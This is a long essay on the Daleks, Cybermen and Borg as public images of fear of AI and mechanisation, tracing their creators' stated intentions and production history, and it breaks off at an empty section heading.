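# The Borg, the Daleks and the Cybermen as public images of the fear of artificial intelligence and mechanisation

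## What the three villains are and what is claimed about them

The Borg, the Daleks and the Cybermen are fictional villains from two long-running science fiction franchises. The Daleks (1963) and the Cybermen (1966) first appeared in *Doctor Who*, the BBC's television series about the Doctor, a traveller in time and space. The Borg (1989) first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an American series about the crew of a starship, the Enterprise. All three join living flesh to machinery and try to conquer or absorb everyone else. They are all "machine collectives", meaning fictional groups of machines or part-machine beings that act as a unit.

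People often say that these villains shaped how the public imagines dangerous artificial intelligence, and that they are good models of an alien machine mind because they care nothing for culture or feeling. Both statements combine several different claims and omit the awkward fact that none of the three is an artificial intelligence.

### Daleks, Cybermen and Borg

The Daleks' first serial ran for seven weeks, from 21 December 1963 to 1 February 1964. Its audience grew from 6.9 million for the opening episode to 10.4 million for each of the last two, by the figures in Doctor Who Online's *The Daleks (Doctor Who Season 1 Serial 2)*. On screen a Dalek is an armoured casing that glides along the floor, with a single eye on a stalk, a gun and a sucker-tipped arm. A creature lives inside it. Terry Nation, who wrote the serial, supplied the history in an interview for Radio Times' *As the Daleks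 threaten life on Earth* (1964). Two races on the planet Skaro fought an atomic war and the survivors mutated. One group went underground to escape the radiation, and their bodies changed so much that they needed vehicles to get about in. The thing viewers call a Dalek is "simply a travel machine". (A 1975 serial revised this history and gave the Daleks a creator, the scientist Davros, who bred hatred into them.)

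Daleks want to rule and to exterminate anything that is not a Dalek, but they also enslave people. In their second serial, set in an occupied England in 2164, they march slaves from all over Britain to a mine in Bedfordshire and operate on captives to turn them into obedient "Robomen".

The Cybermen first appeared in *The Tenth Planet*, which the BBC broadcast in four parts between 8 and 29 October 1966, according to DoctorWho.tv. They are tall silver figures with blank cloth faces and, in this first version, bare human hands. They come from Mondas, a lost twin of the Earth. In TARDIS Guide's transcript, one of them explains that the people of Mondas were living shorter and shorter lives, so their scientists and doctors devised spare parts for the body until they could replace nearly all of it. They also removed certain "weaknesses", by which the Cyberman means emotions.

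The Cybermen want to survive. Mondas is draining energy from the Earth and will continue until none is left. When the Doctor's companion Polly protests that millions will die, the Cyberman replies, "Your deaths will not affect us." It has already proposed, partly as an offer and partly as an order, to take the humans in the room back to Mondas, where they will become like the Cybermen and have no need of emotions. In the 1967 serials, Cybermen make no such offer and simply tell their captives that they will be converted. Conversion, here and below, means the forced replacement of a person's body and the removal of their emotions.

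The Borg first appeared more than twenty years later, in an episode called "Q Who", which Tor.com's *Star Trek* rewatch (2011) dates to 8 May 1989. Q, a nearly all-powerful being, sends the Enterprise across the galaxy to show its captain, Jean-Luc Picard, that his crew is not ready for what is out there. They meet a vast cube-shaped ship full of grey-skinned figures with machinery in place of an eye or an arm. These drones have no names and, in this episode, no leader. They ignore people who board their ship because they don't see them as a threat. Q tells Picard that the Borg want to consume the ship's technology and have no interest in political conquest, wealth or power.

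Their interest in people grew afterwards. In "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990) they capture Picard, fit him with implants, and use what he knows to destroy a fleet. This is called assimilation, the forced absorption of people, knowledge and technology into the Borg collective. Most viewers now remember the Borg for this and for the announcement that resistance is futile. Later stories gave them a goal, "perfection", and the 1996 film *Star Trek: First Contact* gave them a queen.

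The three villains treat people differently. The Daleks are hostile, wanting others harmed or destroyed for its own sake. The Cybermen of 1966 are closer to indifferent, which means giving no weight to what happens to others. The Borg of "Q Who" are interested in people's equipment rather than the people themselves, and the later Borg regard people as material. Describing all three as cold machine minds, as is common, obscures these differences, which matter a good deal when the villains are compared with real machines.

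### Cyborgs and artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do tasks which need intelligence when people do them. Two kinds of AI come up repeatedly in current discussion, and neither has a living part. A language model is trained on a very large body of text to produce text; the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now use run on language models. An AI agent takes actions over many steps towards a goal, alone or with others.

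A cyborg is part living body and part machine. SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs* defines it as the product of "human/machine hybridization", which is a little narrow for the Daleks, since the creature in the casing is not human. In the broader sense, all three villains are cyborgs. A mutant does the Dalek's thinking, and a Cyberman thinks with a brain that grew in a human-like body. In the Cybermen's first serial, Polly hears about their spare parts and cries out that they are robots, but a Cyberman tells her, "Our brains are just like yours", except that some weaknesses are missing. Great Books Guy (2025), a blog that recaps the series, notes that Q introduces the first Borg drone as an "enhanced humanoid". The Borg are the closest to a borderline case, because the network that joins the drones' minds is itself technology, but the drones it connects are still captured people.

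Both series also featured real AIs, and kept them separate from the cyborgs. A few months before the Cybermen appeared, *Doctor Who* ran *The War Machines*, whose villain is a supercomputer called WOTAN that controls the world's computers over the telephone lines. Kit Pedler, the medical researcher who later invented the Cybermen, advised on it, as Salusbury recounts in *Father of the Cybermen* (2006). *The Next Generation* had Data, an android and one of its heroes. In "Q Who", before the Borg appear, a young engineer says "please" to a drinks dispenser. She then remarks, about the ship's own equipment, that working with so much artificial intelligence can be dehumanising, a line recorded in the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha.

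Mechanisation is a better name for what the villains do to people on screen. It means replacing human work, judgement or body parts with machinery, and also treating people as parts of a machine. Robomen, Cybermen and drones are all people to whom this has literally happened. Stories about AI are about what a machine might do once it can think without us. A story about mechanisation needs no intelligent computer, because its subject is what becomes of a person whom a machine has taken over.

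Still, viewers may not follow these definitions. Polly takes the Cybermen for robots within minutes of meeting them, and in a *Doctor Who* serial later in 1966 the Daleks pass themselves off as robot servants to a colony of humans, who believe them. Someone half-watching at home could easily make the same mistake, but finding out whether many did would take evidence about viewers, which the scripts can't provide.

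A "hive mind" is many bodies or minds linked so closely that they think and act as one. Of the three villains, only the Borg have one. In the 1964 serial the Daleks take orders from a jet-black superior, the Dalek Supreme, so they are an army rather than a hive mind. The Cybermen, too, soon acquired leaders and controllers. The Daleks and Cybermen may still give an audience the impression of a single mind because, like the Borg, they look uniform and move together.

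### The older stock of images

None of this was new in 1963. In *Robots in Science Fiction*, the historian Jim Endersby (2022) traces the fictional robot back to the cotton mill. He describes how the chemist Andrew Ure toured Britain's textile districts and in 1835 celebrated the "Iron Man", a self-acting spinning machine that did skilled work without making demands, and which mill owners had installed to stop strikes. By 1911 the comparison had reversed, with workers likened to machines. The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, whose time-and-motion studies set the pace of every worker's movements, wrote that "in the future the system must be first", and the anarchist Emma Goldman complained in the same year that industry had reduced the worker to "a mere part of a machine".

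Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, gave this worry its best-known name, "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour or drudgery of the kind that serfs owed. Čapek's robots aren't machines. The factory mixes them as paste in a trough and spins their nerves and veins by the mile. As output rises, the price of a robot falls from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years. The robots have no desires, not even to stay alive, until the firm's scientist makes them more sensitive. Then one of them, Radius, refuses to take orders, announces that he wants to be master over people, and leads a revolt that wipes out humanity. Because the original robots were living creatures doing a machine's job, the confusion between artificial people and mechanised people is as old as the word.

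In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), workers toil underground at the machines that keep a rich city running above them, and an inventor builds a metal woman, the *Maschinenmensch* (machine-human), and gives her the face of the woman the workers trust. The film historian James Chapman counts *Metropolis* and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* among the ancestors of the Cybermen. Linked minds like the Borg's have a separate history in print, going back at least to the insect-like moon people of H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* (1901).

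The Cybermen's name has a more technical source. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics: Or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, taking the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for a steersman. The book's central idea is feedback, in which a system compares what it is doing with what it should be doing and corrects the difference, as a thermostat or a hand reaching for a cup does. Because this describes both nerves and circuits, joining the two begins to look like engineering. Clynes and Kline took that step in *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), coining "cyborg" for a human body with added devices that would keep it stable in space without the wearer having to think about them. They were optimistic, and wrote in one heading that the cyborg "Frees Man to Explore". As Salusbury points out, the word "cyborg" was still fairly new when Pedler invented the Cybermen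 six years later. The doctors of Mondas carry out a similar programme, but the people they alter lose the desire to explore.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Both scholars and fans describe the villains as expressions of a fear of machines. Geraghty (2008) argues in *From Balaclavas to Jumpsuits* that *Doctor Who* "addressed key fears present in British society", listing fear of technology first, followed by loss of identity, American economic power and totalitarianism. Geraghty also argues that the meaning of the Cybermen changed over the decades as British audiences came to accept technology in their lives. This kind of argument makes three separate claims, about what the writers put into the episodes, how viewers interpreted them and how a whole society felt, and supports them mainly through close reading of the episodes. A fourth claim is that the villains resemble real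 AI.

1. The makers meant the villains as warnings about machines. The evidence here is scripts, production papers and what the writers and designers said. Statements from the time count for more than reminiscences, because someone asked about a famous creation thirty years on has had thirty years of other people's interpretations to absorb. It also matters whose intention is in question. Pedler's Cybermen scripts, for instance, needed extensive rewriting by the story editor Gerry Davis and others.

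2. Audiences read them as warnings about machines. This calls for evidence from viewers: letters, the broadcasters' audience research, reviews, polls, and the way people use the villains' names in speeches and newspapers. A critic's reading is evidence of what an attentive person can find in an episode. It doesn't tell us how many people found it. A child who hid behind the sofa in 1966 may only have been frightened of the mask.

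3. Exposure to them changed what people think of AI. This is a claim about cause and effect, and the hardest of the four to test. Suppose a survey found that *Doctor Who* viewers worry more about AI than other people do. The programme might have made them worry, or worriers might be drawn to the programme, or both might go with age or education. An experiment can separate these possibilities by assigning people at random to watch one thing or another and then asking their opinions. What it usually measures, though, is an effect some minutes after a single viewing, and the claim is about decades of television.

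4. The villains resemble real or possible machine minds. Nothing about writers or audiences bears on this one. For possible minds the evidence is philosophical argument about what an intelligence without human feelings would want and do. For real ones it is the observed behaviour of AI systems, above all of AI agents working in groups, since the villains are groups.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A writer might have been thinking of surgery while the audience thought of computers, and the AI agents of 2026 might behave like neither. If the agents did resemble the villains, the likeness would be real even if no writer had intended it.

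The evidence also varies in how directly it concerns these villains. Much of the research on fiction and attitudes to AI covers science fiction as a whole, or films such as *The Terminator*, whose killer is a machine covered in living tissue that takes its orders from a computer. A finding about *The Terminator* applies to the Daleks only if both affect people in the same way, which would need to be shown.

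## What the makers of the Daleks and Cybermen said and wrote

The men who made the Daleks and the Cybermen gave plenty of interviews but seldom talked about thinking machines in them. Terry Nation, who wrote the first Dalek serial, talked about Nazis and officials, while Kit Pedler, who had the idea for the Cybermen, talked about surgeons and systems analysts. Pedler also had an idea for a story about a dangerous computer, but it became a separate serial with its own villain.

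### Terry Nation and the Nazis

Nation grew up in Cardiff during the Second World War. His father was in the army and his mother was an air-raid warden, so he sometimes sat alone in the shelter while German planes bombed the city. He recalled this in Starburst's *Terry Nation*, an interview that the interviewer dates to 1978 in HuffPost UK's *Terry Nation, Creator of The Daleks, 'Blake's 7' and 'Survivors'* (2011). Nation said that men had been trying to kill him, "not personally, but they wouldn't mind if they killed me".

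When the interviewer asked whom he had based the Daleks on, Nation said he couldn't isolate one character but added, "I suppose you could say the Nazis." He also joked that the Germans were the real inventors of "Exterminate". He described a recurring nightmare in which he is driving fast, the windscreen turns opaque, and everybody he begs for help turns out to be one of "Them". The Daleks are all "Them", he said, the "unhearing, unthinking, blanked-out face of authority" that destroys people because it wants to.

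By then fifteen years had passed, and Nation admitted that he had steered the Daleks further towards this idea of authority "over the years". In 1964 he had described them more simply to Radio Times, as "utterly brutal, totally without moral responsibility" and unable to tell good from evil. There is nothing about Nazis in the article. In Doctor Who Cuttings Archive's *Man of the Daleks*, an interview that the magazine Starlog printed in 1999, two years after his death, he remembered being aware of "a kind of Nazi feeling". He rejected a co-author's suggestion that the first serial was a reminder of the threat of nuclear war, calling it "a clever afterthought". His denial is odd, since an atomic war sets up the entire plot. But he had written all seven episodes in seven days before leaving for another job, and may have meant only that he wasn't trying to teach anybody anything.

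The 1963 script is better evidence than the interviews, and it supports the Nazi reading. The Daleks share their planet with the Thals, peaceful farmers who also survived the war. *Overall Episode Number* (2014), a blog about the series, points out that the Thals have come near the Dalek city because they are starving. The Daleks lure them in with food and open fire. Ian, one of the Doctor's companions, decides that the Daleks kill the Thals out of dislike for anyone unlike themselves. Later the Daleks raise their eyestalks and plungers and shout that they will be masters of the planet. The Sci-Fi Christian's *Retro TARDIS Talk* (2013) describes this as having "Sieg Heil-esque intensity", but objects that Ian has no evidence for his theory when he states it. The objection is fair, and in this first story the Daleks have a practical motive as well as a racial one. They have just discovered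 that they need radiation to live, and they plan to release more of it, which would kill the Thals anyway.

Later writers made the Daleks' hatred of anything different much more explicit. In the 2005 episode "Dalek", Van Statten, an American collector, keeps a Dalek in his basement and assumes he can bargain with it because everything needs something. The Doctor replies that all it needs is to kill every living creature. He explains that, to the Dalek, "anything different is wrong", and calls this "the ultimate in racial cleansing" (TARDIS Guide transcript). When the Dalek absorbs some human feeling from the Doctor's companion Rose, it can't bear the contamination and destroys itself.

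The Daleks' makers took away pity and affection but left racial hatred, which is an emotion, so the common description of the Daleks as emotionless machines is wrong. A being with no emotions would have no reason to care whether the Thals looked like Daleks.

Nation expressed his worry about technology in a different programme, *Survivors*, about life after a plague has killed most people. He told *Starburst* that the series came from concern about "our increasing reliance on technology". He said that he belonged to the generation that had landed men on the moon, but that he didn't know how to make an iron axe-head.

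### Hiding the man inside

Nation's directions for the first serial describe "hideous machine like creatures", legless and without human features. The Daleks' mechanical look starts there, but Nation's reasons had to do with monsters rather than machines. He didn't want viewers to see a man dressed up, and in the Doctor Who Cuttings Archive interview he said that a monster with legs always reminds people, at the back of their minds, of the actor in the costume. He had watched the Georgian State Dancers, whose long skirts hid their feet so that they seemed to glide, and wanted the Daleks to move the same way.

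Raymond Cusick, the BBC designer who had to build the Daleks, also wanted them to have neither the shape nor the height of a man, he told an interviewer, according to The Times' *Ray Cusick* (2013). "So I drew a seat, 18 inches high," he recalled in an article kept by the Doctor Who Cuttings Archive. He put the operator on the seat and drew the Dalek around him.

In Television Heaven's *Ray Cusick Interview* (2001), Cusick said that he also built the Dalek city to Dalek height, about five foot two, so that human actors had to stoop in the corridors. He recalled that members of the cast brought their children to the first rehearsals, where the children chatted happily with the Dalek operators. When the operators got into the casings and started to move, the children screamed and ran out of the studio.

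In *The man who makes Daleks* (1964), a Daily Worker interview given while he was still working on the series, Cusick said he had wanted clear plastic casings so that viewers could see things "whizzing around" inside, but they were too expensive. He had also planned arms that could grip objects, but those cost too much as well, so the Daleks got suckers. The production team had decided that the creatures inside were mutants, "just a brain and tentacles", living in "a robot mechanism which did the work for them".

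Comparing the two interviews also gives some idea of how reliable a maker's memory is. In 1964 Cusick said he had £700 to make six Daleks and managed only four. In 2001 he remembered making four for about £250.

### Davros and the Dalek that offered tea

In 1975 Nation gave the Daleks an inventor, Davros, partly because he had come to find conversations with Daleks boring and Davros could take over some of the talking, as he said in the Doctor Who Cuttings Archive interview. *Genesis of the Daleks* opens with soldiers in gas masks climbing out of trenches into machine-gun fire, which TARDIS Guide's *Genesis of the Daleks* compares to the First World War. The Doctor's people, the Time Lords, send him there to prevent the Daleks' creation, or at least alter their genetic development so that they become "less aggressive creatures", in the words quoted on IMDb's *Genesis of the Daleks*.

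Davros is the chief scientist of the Kaleds, who have been fighting the Thals for generations. Chemical weapons have damaged the Kaleds' genes, and Davros has worked out what they will eventually mutate into. He builds an armoured travel machine for that final form. Then he alters the creatures to remove conscience and pity, which he considers weaknesses in a species that means to survive. Other Kaled scientists protest, and he has them killed. In the last episode the Daleks start shooting his loyal followers too. Davros begs them to have pity, and a Dalek answers that the word is "not registered in my vocabulary bank".

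A vocabulary bank is part of a computer, but this Dalek began as a living thing in a laboratory tank. Nation blurred the difference between creature and machine in the same way when he told *Starburst* that Davros was "perpetuating his image in his machines". Of all the Dalek stories, *Genesis* is the closest to the familiar plot of an inventor losing control of an invention. Davros's mistake is unusual, though, because the Daleks work as he designed them. He wanted creatures that would kill anything that wasn't a Dalek, and forgot that this included him.

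Nation's next Dalek script, *Destiny of the Daleks* (1979), went further and treated the Daleks almost as robots. They are at war with androids called the Movellans. Each side's battle computers can predict the other's moves, so the two fleets have faced each other for centuries without firing a shot. The Daleks dig up Davros, hoping a living mind can break the deadlock. The Doctor explains the problem by playing rock, paper, scissors with the Movellans, who always draw against each other and always lose to him. The deadlock is a real idea about machine reasoning, but it conflicts with the rest of the series, because a Dalek already has a living mind.

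Mark Gatiss's 2010 episode *Victory of the Daleks* builds its plot on people mistaking Daleks for robots. During the Blitz, Winston Churchill shows the Doctor his new secret weapon, khaki-painted Daleks that he calls "Ironsides" and believes a scientist named Bracewell invented. They shoot down German bombers, carry files and offer people tea. The Doctor insists that they are murderous aliens, but Churchill is losing a war and doesn't want to listen. The first half of the episode would work as a story about military AI, in which a government under pressure accepts a machine because it is useful, although nobody can check its goals.

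But the Daleks are only pretending to be machines, and their scheme is about race. They own a device that can breed new Daleks, but it won't work for them because it doesn't recognise them as pure. They need the Doctor, their oldest enemy, to identify them as Daleks out loud. When he does, the device produces a new generation, whose first act is to exterminate the old Daleks as inferior, and the old Daleks accept this. Bracewell turns out to be a robot with human memories and a bomb inside him. He is the only artificial person in the story, and he is humane. The Doctor and his companion Amy stop the bomb by getting him to remember a woman he loved.

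In "Into the Dalek" (2014), a mechanical fault has made one Dalek good, and when the Doctor repairs the fault, the Dalek goes back to killing. This is harder to reconcile with the rest, because it makes the Dalek's hatred depend at least partly on its hardware. The Doctor tries to restore its goodness by showing it the beauty of the universe through his own mind, but the Dalek finds his hatred of Daleks there and adopts that instead.

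### Kit Pedler, Gerry Davis and the computer in the tower

Pedler was a scientist before he worked in television. He had two doctorates and ran a small anatomy department at the Institute of Ophthalmology in London, where he studied the retina. According to Salusbury, he published 38 medical papers. In 1966 Innes Lloyd, the producer of *Doctor Who*, wanted a scientist who could suggest stories, and Gerry Davis, the programme's story editor, became Pedler's writing partner.

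Their first joint idea came from seeing the new Post Office Tower through Pedler's laboratory window. They worked out how a computer at the top of the tower might take over the world, and Ian Stuart Black turned this into the script of *The War Machines*, as We Are Cult's *The man behind the Cybermen* describes. The BBC paid Pedler £25 an episode for his help.

WOTAN, the computer in the tower, can think for itself. Its makers announce at a press conference that they will soon connect it to other important computers around the world. WOTAN has already concluded that the world can't progress any further with human beings in charge. It has no body and can't do much on its own, so it takes control of people, some of them over the telephone, and makes them build armed, mobile computers in London warehouses. Some workers collapse from exhaustion, and the others carry on. The Doctor captures one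 of these war machines, reprograms it and sends it up the tower to destroy WOTAN.

*The War Machines* comes closer to present-day worries about AI than any other story in this section. Its computer, WOTAN, reasons that it should take over, can spread through a network, and has people who carry out its instructions. The story has no cyborgs, and WOTAN never returned to the television series.

Pedler explained where the Cybermen came from in Radio Times' *The day a Cyberman went shopping in St. Pancras* (1968), two years after their first appearance. He briefly described the earlier serial as one about "a mad computer". He said the Cybermen began with a conversation in the garden with his wife, who was also a doctor, about spare-part surgery, the replacement of limbs and organs with mechanical ones. They imagined a patient with so many replacements that he no longer knew whether he was a human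 being or a machine.

This wasn't far-fetched at the time. Salusbury mentions a Soviet artificial hand that could work faster than a natural one, and experts who proposed connecting amputees' nerve endings directly to machinery. Pedler came to think badly of the medical profession. He said that medical school had turned him out as an efficient technician, "woefully bereft as a healer", and complained that a heart transplant took £18,000 and 25 graduates to give a patient seven more months. Surgeons carried out the first human heart transplant in December 1967, so he made at least the second complaint after creating the Cybermen, and it may show what he came to believe rather than what he had in mind when he created them.

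Pedler might have developed the idea differently without Davis. He admitted to borrowing from the Treens, the green and coldly logical villains of the *Dan Dare* comic strip, and at first he pictured the Cybermen as "space monks". Davis asked him what he thought about current trends in medicine and pushed him to write about that. The medical fear was Pedler's, but Davis, a television professional, saw that it would frighten other people.

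Pedler expressed a second fear in the Radio Times interview, about offices and cities. He had taken a man in a Cyberman costume into a busy shopping area near his laboratory, almost blocked the street and got into trouble with the police. He wanted to see how people would react and, he admitted, to be a nuisance, but he was also protesting against conformity. He said that people in modern cities live in "multi-storied beehives", where systems analysts order their entire lives. A systems analyst breaks an organisation's work down into steps, often so that a computer can handle some of them. Pedler found it "loathsome and degrading" to think of individuals in this way. The interviewer reports that Pedler saw stronger links between this and the Cybermen "than he supposed existed", so he may have noticed the connection only after writing them.

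Both of Pedler's fears were about mechanisation. He feared what surgeons might do to a patient's body and what planners were already doing to everyone's working day.

### An argument at the South Pole

*The Tenth Planet* has the fullest statement of what the Cybermen are supposed to be, much of it in one long scene in the second episode. Three Cybermen have taken over a tracking station at the South Pole while two astronauts are in trouble overhead. The Cyberman who speaks is named Krail, though most later Cybermen are unnamed.

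When Krail announces that the astronauts won't return, Polly asks whether he cares, and he asks why he should. She says that they are people and they are going to die. Krail answers that people are dying everywhere on Earth and she doesn't care about them. Polly replies that these deaths are avoidable. That isn't a very good reply, because many of the deaths elsewhere are avoidable too. Krail doesn't press the point, but he briefly has the better of the argument.

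Polly then asks Krail whether he wouldn't care about someone who was suffering. In TARDIS Guide's transcript he answers, "There would be no need. We do not feel pain." Polly says, "But we do." Krail treats sympathy as useful only to those who can suffer themselves, so a being without pain can drop it. Polly's objection is that her pain still matters even though he can't feel any.

In the last part of the argument, about survival, Krail says that the Cybermen can't stop Mondas from draining the Earth, and he takes no pleasure in this. He offers the people in the room a place on Mondas, with "freedom from disease, protection against heat and cold, true mastery", and asks whether they would rather die in misery. The Doctor asks if the Cybermen have no emotions, and names love, pride, hate and fear. A Cyberman who fits Krail's description would lack the hate that is essential to a Dalek.

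Meanwhile, Krail is using a small microphone to record everybody's name, age and occupation. Barclay, the physicist who leads the station's scientists, asks how long the energy drain will last, and Krail answers, "Until it is all gone. Age." This is the same kind of horror Pedler described to Radio Times, in which people become entries in somebody's system.

Pedler and Davis didn't present emotion as wholly good. The station's commander, General Cutler, learns that his son has gone up alone in another spacecraft. To save him, Cutler decides to fire a doomsday bomb at Mondas, against orders. Barclay warns him that the radiation could kill everything on the side of the Earth facing the blast. Cutler loves his son enough to take that risk, and Polly remarks that he seems to be enjoying himself.

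The scene isn't fully consistent. Krail claims not to understand the word "feelings" only a few minutes after explaining that his people had removed their emotions. The writers were already having trouble keeping the character emotionless.

### Tombs, companies and upgrades

In *The Tomb of the Cybermen* (1967), by Pedler and Davis, an archaeological expedition opens a frozen city where the last Cybermen are hibernating. One member, Eric Klieg, belongs to the Brotherhood of Logicians, a society of very intelligent people who believe their intelligence entitles them to power. He expects the Cybermen to see him as a natural ally and has never considered what they might want him for. The Cybermen filled the building with logical puzzles so that only clever people, who make good Cybermen, could get in and wake them. Their Controller tells the expedition, "You shall be like us."

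The serial also has the first character to recover from conversion. The Cybermen fit Toberman, a servant, with a mechanical arm and control him until the Doctor appeals to him as a man who isn't a slave. He then attacks the Controller.

*The Invasion* (1968) linked the Cybermen to big business. Derrick Sherwin wrote the script and, in Salusbury's judgement, made only casual use of Pedler's ideas. Tobias Vaughn heads International Electromatics, a company that dominates the world's electronics, and has secretly allied himself with the Cybermen. The company's products all contain a circuit through which the Cybermen can paralyse the population. Vaughn has accepted a Cyberman's body from the neck down but kept his own brain, because he means to cheat his partners. He has also imprisoned a scientist whose machine can transmit emotions. When Vaughn tries it on a Cyberman, the creature goes mad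 with fear, so removing its emotions had not removed its brain's ability to feel them.

The serial has a comic scene with an actual computer, the company's automatic reception desk. When its recorded voice refuses to help the Doctor's companion Zoe, a mathematician, she gives it a problem in the programming language ALGOL that it can't solve, and it blows up.

In 2006, Tom MacRae's "Rise of the Cybermen" and "The Age of Steel" brought the Cybermen back in the revived *Doctor Who*, with a new origin in a parallel London. John Lumic, the dying owner of Cybus Industries, wants to preserve the human brain in a steel body. He sells earpieces that download the news directly into people's heads, and a single signal makes everyone wearing them walk quietly into his factories. The Cybermen call themselves "Human Point Two" and describe conversion as the ultimate upgrade. Lumic intends to delay his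 own conversion until his last breath, but the Cybermen convert him at once.

Each of these Cybermen contains a device that suppresses its emotions. The Doctor's companion Mickey finds the code that switches the device off, the Doctor transmits the code, and Cybermen throughout the factory see what has happened to them, cry out and die. MacRae's script keeps Pedler's idea but replaces the surgeon with a technology company and the patients with customers who bought the equipment themselves.

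Steven Moffat returned to the hospital in 2017 with "World Enough and Time", set on a colony ship stuck near a black hole, where generations of people have lived in worsening air. Doctors are converting them so that they can survive a journey to the upper decks. In one ward, a row of bandaged patients press buttons that make an electronic voice repeat the word "pain", and a nurse turns the volume down. Later the surgeon shows the Doctor's companion Bill the headpiece that every Cyberman wears. He tells her that it won't stop her feeling pain but will stop her caring about it.

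In the second part, "The Doctor Falls", the Doctor says that Cybermen arise wherever there are people, by parallel evolution. He sums them up as "People plus technology minus humanity", then mentions the internet and its comment sections. This explained why the series had given the Cybermen several incompatible origins, but it also changed what they mean. In 1966 they resulted from one civilisation's decision under pressure. In Moffat's version any society like ours will end up making them, and no particular scientist or company is to blame.

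### Cybermen with grudges

Over sixty years, many of the writers who took over the Cybermen found it hard to write characters without emotions. In *The Moonbase* (1967), when somebody mentions revenge, a Cyberman asks what that is. A serial eight years later was called *Revenge of the Cybermen*. It was credited to Gerry Davis, who had helped to invent the Cybermen, but the script editor, Robert Holmes, rewrote it heavily. The few surviving Cybermen want to blow up Voga, an asteroid made of gold, because gold is lethal to them and humans used it to win the last war. The title presents this as revenge, though it could be defended as strategy. Their leader also struts about with his hands on his hips and loses his temper when the Doctor insults him.

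*Earthshock* (1982) presents the Cybermen as emotionless but gives their leader apparent emotions. The Cyber Leader and the Doctor debate the value of emotion, and the Doctor defends small pleasures such as smelling a flower or eating a well-prepared meal. The Leader calls these irrelevant, then notices that the Doctor is fond of his companion Tegan and threatens to kill her, which gets him what he wants. This is an intelligent tactic for a being that understands feelings but has none. Yet the Leader also greets good news with a hearty "Excellent!" and seems to enjoy himself.

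Ashad, the main Cyberman of the 2020 series, is a half-converted man who still has all his rage. The writer, Chris Chibnall, deliberately broke the rule that Cybermen have no emotions. Ashad volunteered for conversion, and he wants to rid the Cybermen of their last living parts. The Master, another of the Doctor's old enemies, is unimpressed because this would just make them robots, which he finds duller. It had taken more than fifty years for a character to point out the difference between a Cyberman and a machine.

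The series had already included a Cyberman that was only a machine. In "The Time of the Doctor" (2013) the Doctor carries a severed Cyberman head, which he calls Handles, with nothing organic left in it. It answers questions, reminds him of things and keeps him company for centuries, and he weeps when it breaks down.

The *Doctor Who* series of 2024 and 2025, which Russell T Davies ran, had several stories about AI but didn't use Daleks or Cybermen as the villains. In Moffat's "Boom" (2024), an arms company's algorithm keeps a war going against an enemy that doesn't exist, and holds casualties at a level good for sales. In Davies's "Dot and Bubble" (2024), the floating devices that manage the lives of rich young people have come to hate their users, and feed them to monsters in alphabetical order. In "The Robot Revolution" (2025), also by Davies, robots serve a tyrant known as the AI Generator.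 Davies uses the audience's expectation of an evil computer to hide that the tyrant is a cyborg. Everybody has misread a small L as a capital I, and the tyrant is Al, short for Alan, a possessive former boyfriend whose body has fused with the machinery.

Writers who wanted a story about AI in those years invented something new, as Pedler and Davis had done with WOTAN. If the Daleks or Cybermen had been the programme's established way of dealing with AI, this would have been the obvious time to use them.

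### What the makers could and couldn't know

The evidence of what the writers intended is fairly good for the Cybermen. Pedler gave his account two years after the event, the dialogue of *The Tenth Planet* agrees with it, and he had written about a computer separately. The evidence for the Daleks is less clear. Nation's remarks about the Nazis are late and a little hesitant, but the scripts make them believable. Neither man said in these interviews that he had meant his creatures as a warning about artificial intelligence.

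Nation based an episode of his later series *Blake's 7* on Syria's intervention in Lebanon, but he guaranteed Starburst that "99.9% of people" who saw it would notice no political significance at all. He was just as confident that people saw the Daleks as officialdom, though he gave no evidence beyond his own impression. He remembered thousands of letters arriving by the sackload at the start. These show that the Daleks were popular, but we would have to read them to learn what the people who sent them thought a Dalek stood for.

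In a 1964 interview for the Daily Worker, Cusick told the reporter, Bert Baker, that a Dalek was a mutant with a brain and tentacles. In the same article, Baker calls the Daleks "squat robots with tinny voices" and writes that children, and a few parents, had flooded the BBC with requests for instructions on building one at home. Cusick made one for the children's programme *Blue Peter*, for ten shillings and sixpence.

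## What the makers of the Borg said and wrote

Maurice Hurley, the writer and producer who invented the Borg, based his first idea for them on insects. In its first season, *The Next Generation* had tried to make villains of the Ferengi, a species of greedy traders, but they came across as comical. The series needed an enemy that the crew could not reason with or beat.

### Insects on a television budget

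Hurley described his idea in the March 1990 issue of the magazine Starlog, which Memory Alpha quotes. He had wanted a race of insects but couldn't afford one, and the Borg were "a variation of an insect mentality". He liked that mentality because it was relentless. "They don't care," he said. "They have no mercy, no feelings toward you." He added that they wouldn't care if all of them died on the way to their goal.

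Hurley was speaking less than a year after "Q Who" and before the Borg's second story, so he was describing his own version of them, before other writers changed it. He wanted viewers to fear an attitude, and he compared the Borg to insects without mentioning computers.

Hurley had planned to introduce the Borg gradually, over three linked stories. In "Conspiracy" (1988), parasites take over senior Starfleet officers, and Hurley meant to reveal later that the parasites were part of the Borg. In "The Neutral Zone" (1988), somebody has scooped entire outposts off their planets. A writers' strike that year ended the plan. CBR's *TV Legends* raises the question of whether the insect version of the Borg might have been kept if Hurley had been able to introduce it on schedule. Even without the insects, "Q Who" went $50,000 over budget because of the Borg costumes, according to TrekCore.

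Durinda Rice Wood, who designed those costumes, recalled in Forgotten Trek's *Creating the Borg* that the producers wanted a cyborg that was "cold and like an automaton", with no emotions, and that they wanted the Borg to look alike. Wood was tired of clean stainless steel and took her inspiration from H. R. Giger, the Swiss artist who had worked on the film *Alien*. She imagined that the drones lived for centuries and replaced body parts as they wore out. Since one person's hip fails before another's, she gave each drone different machinery, despite the producers' request for uniformity.

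Michael Westmore, the makeup designer, gave the drones a zombie's pallor so that viewers would see a creature nobody could negotiate with. For the voice, the sound team combined recordings of Hurley, the director Rob Bowman and Bowman's assistant. The sound editor Bill Wistrom said the team layered the recordings to sound like eight million people.

TrekToday later announced a radio interview in which Hurley would explain why he had created the Borg and discuss threats to individuality in the twenty-first century. The programme's theme was the darker side of collective consciousness. By then other writers had made lost individuality the main subject of Borg stories, so the announcement is weak evidence of what Hurley had in mind in 1989.

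### From equipment to people

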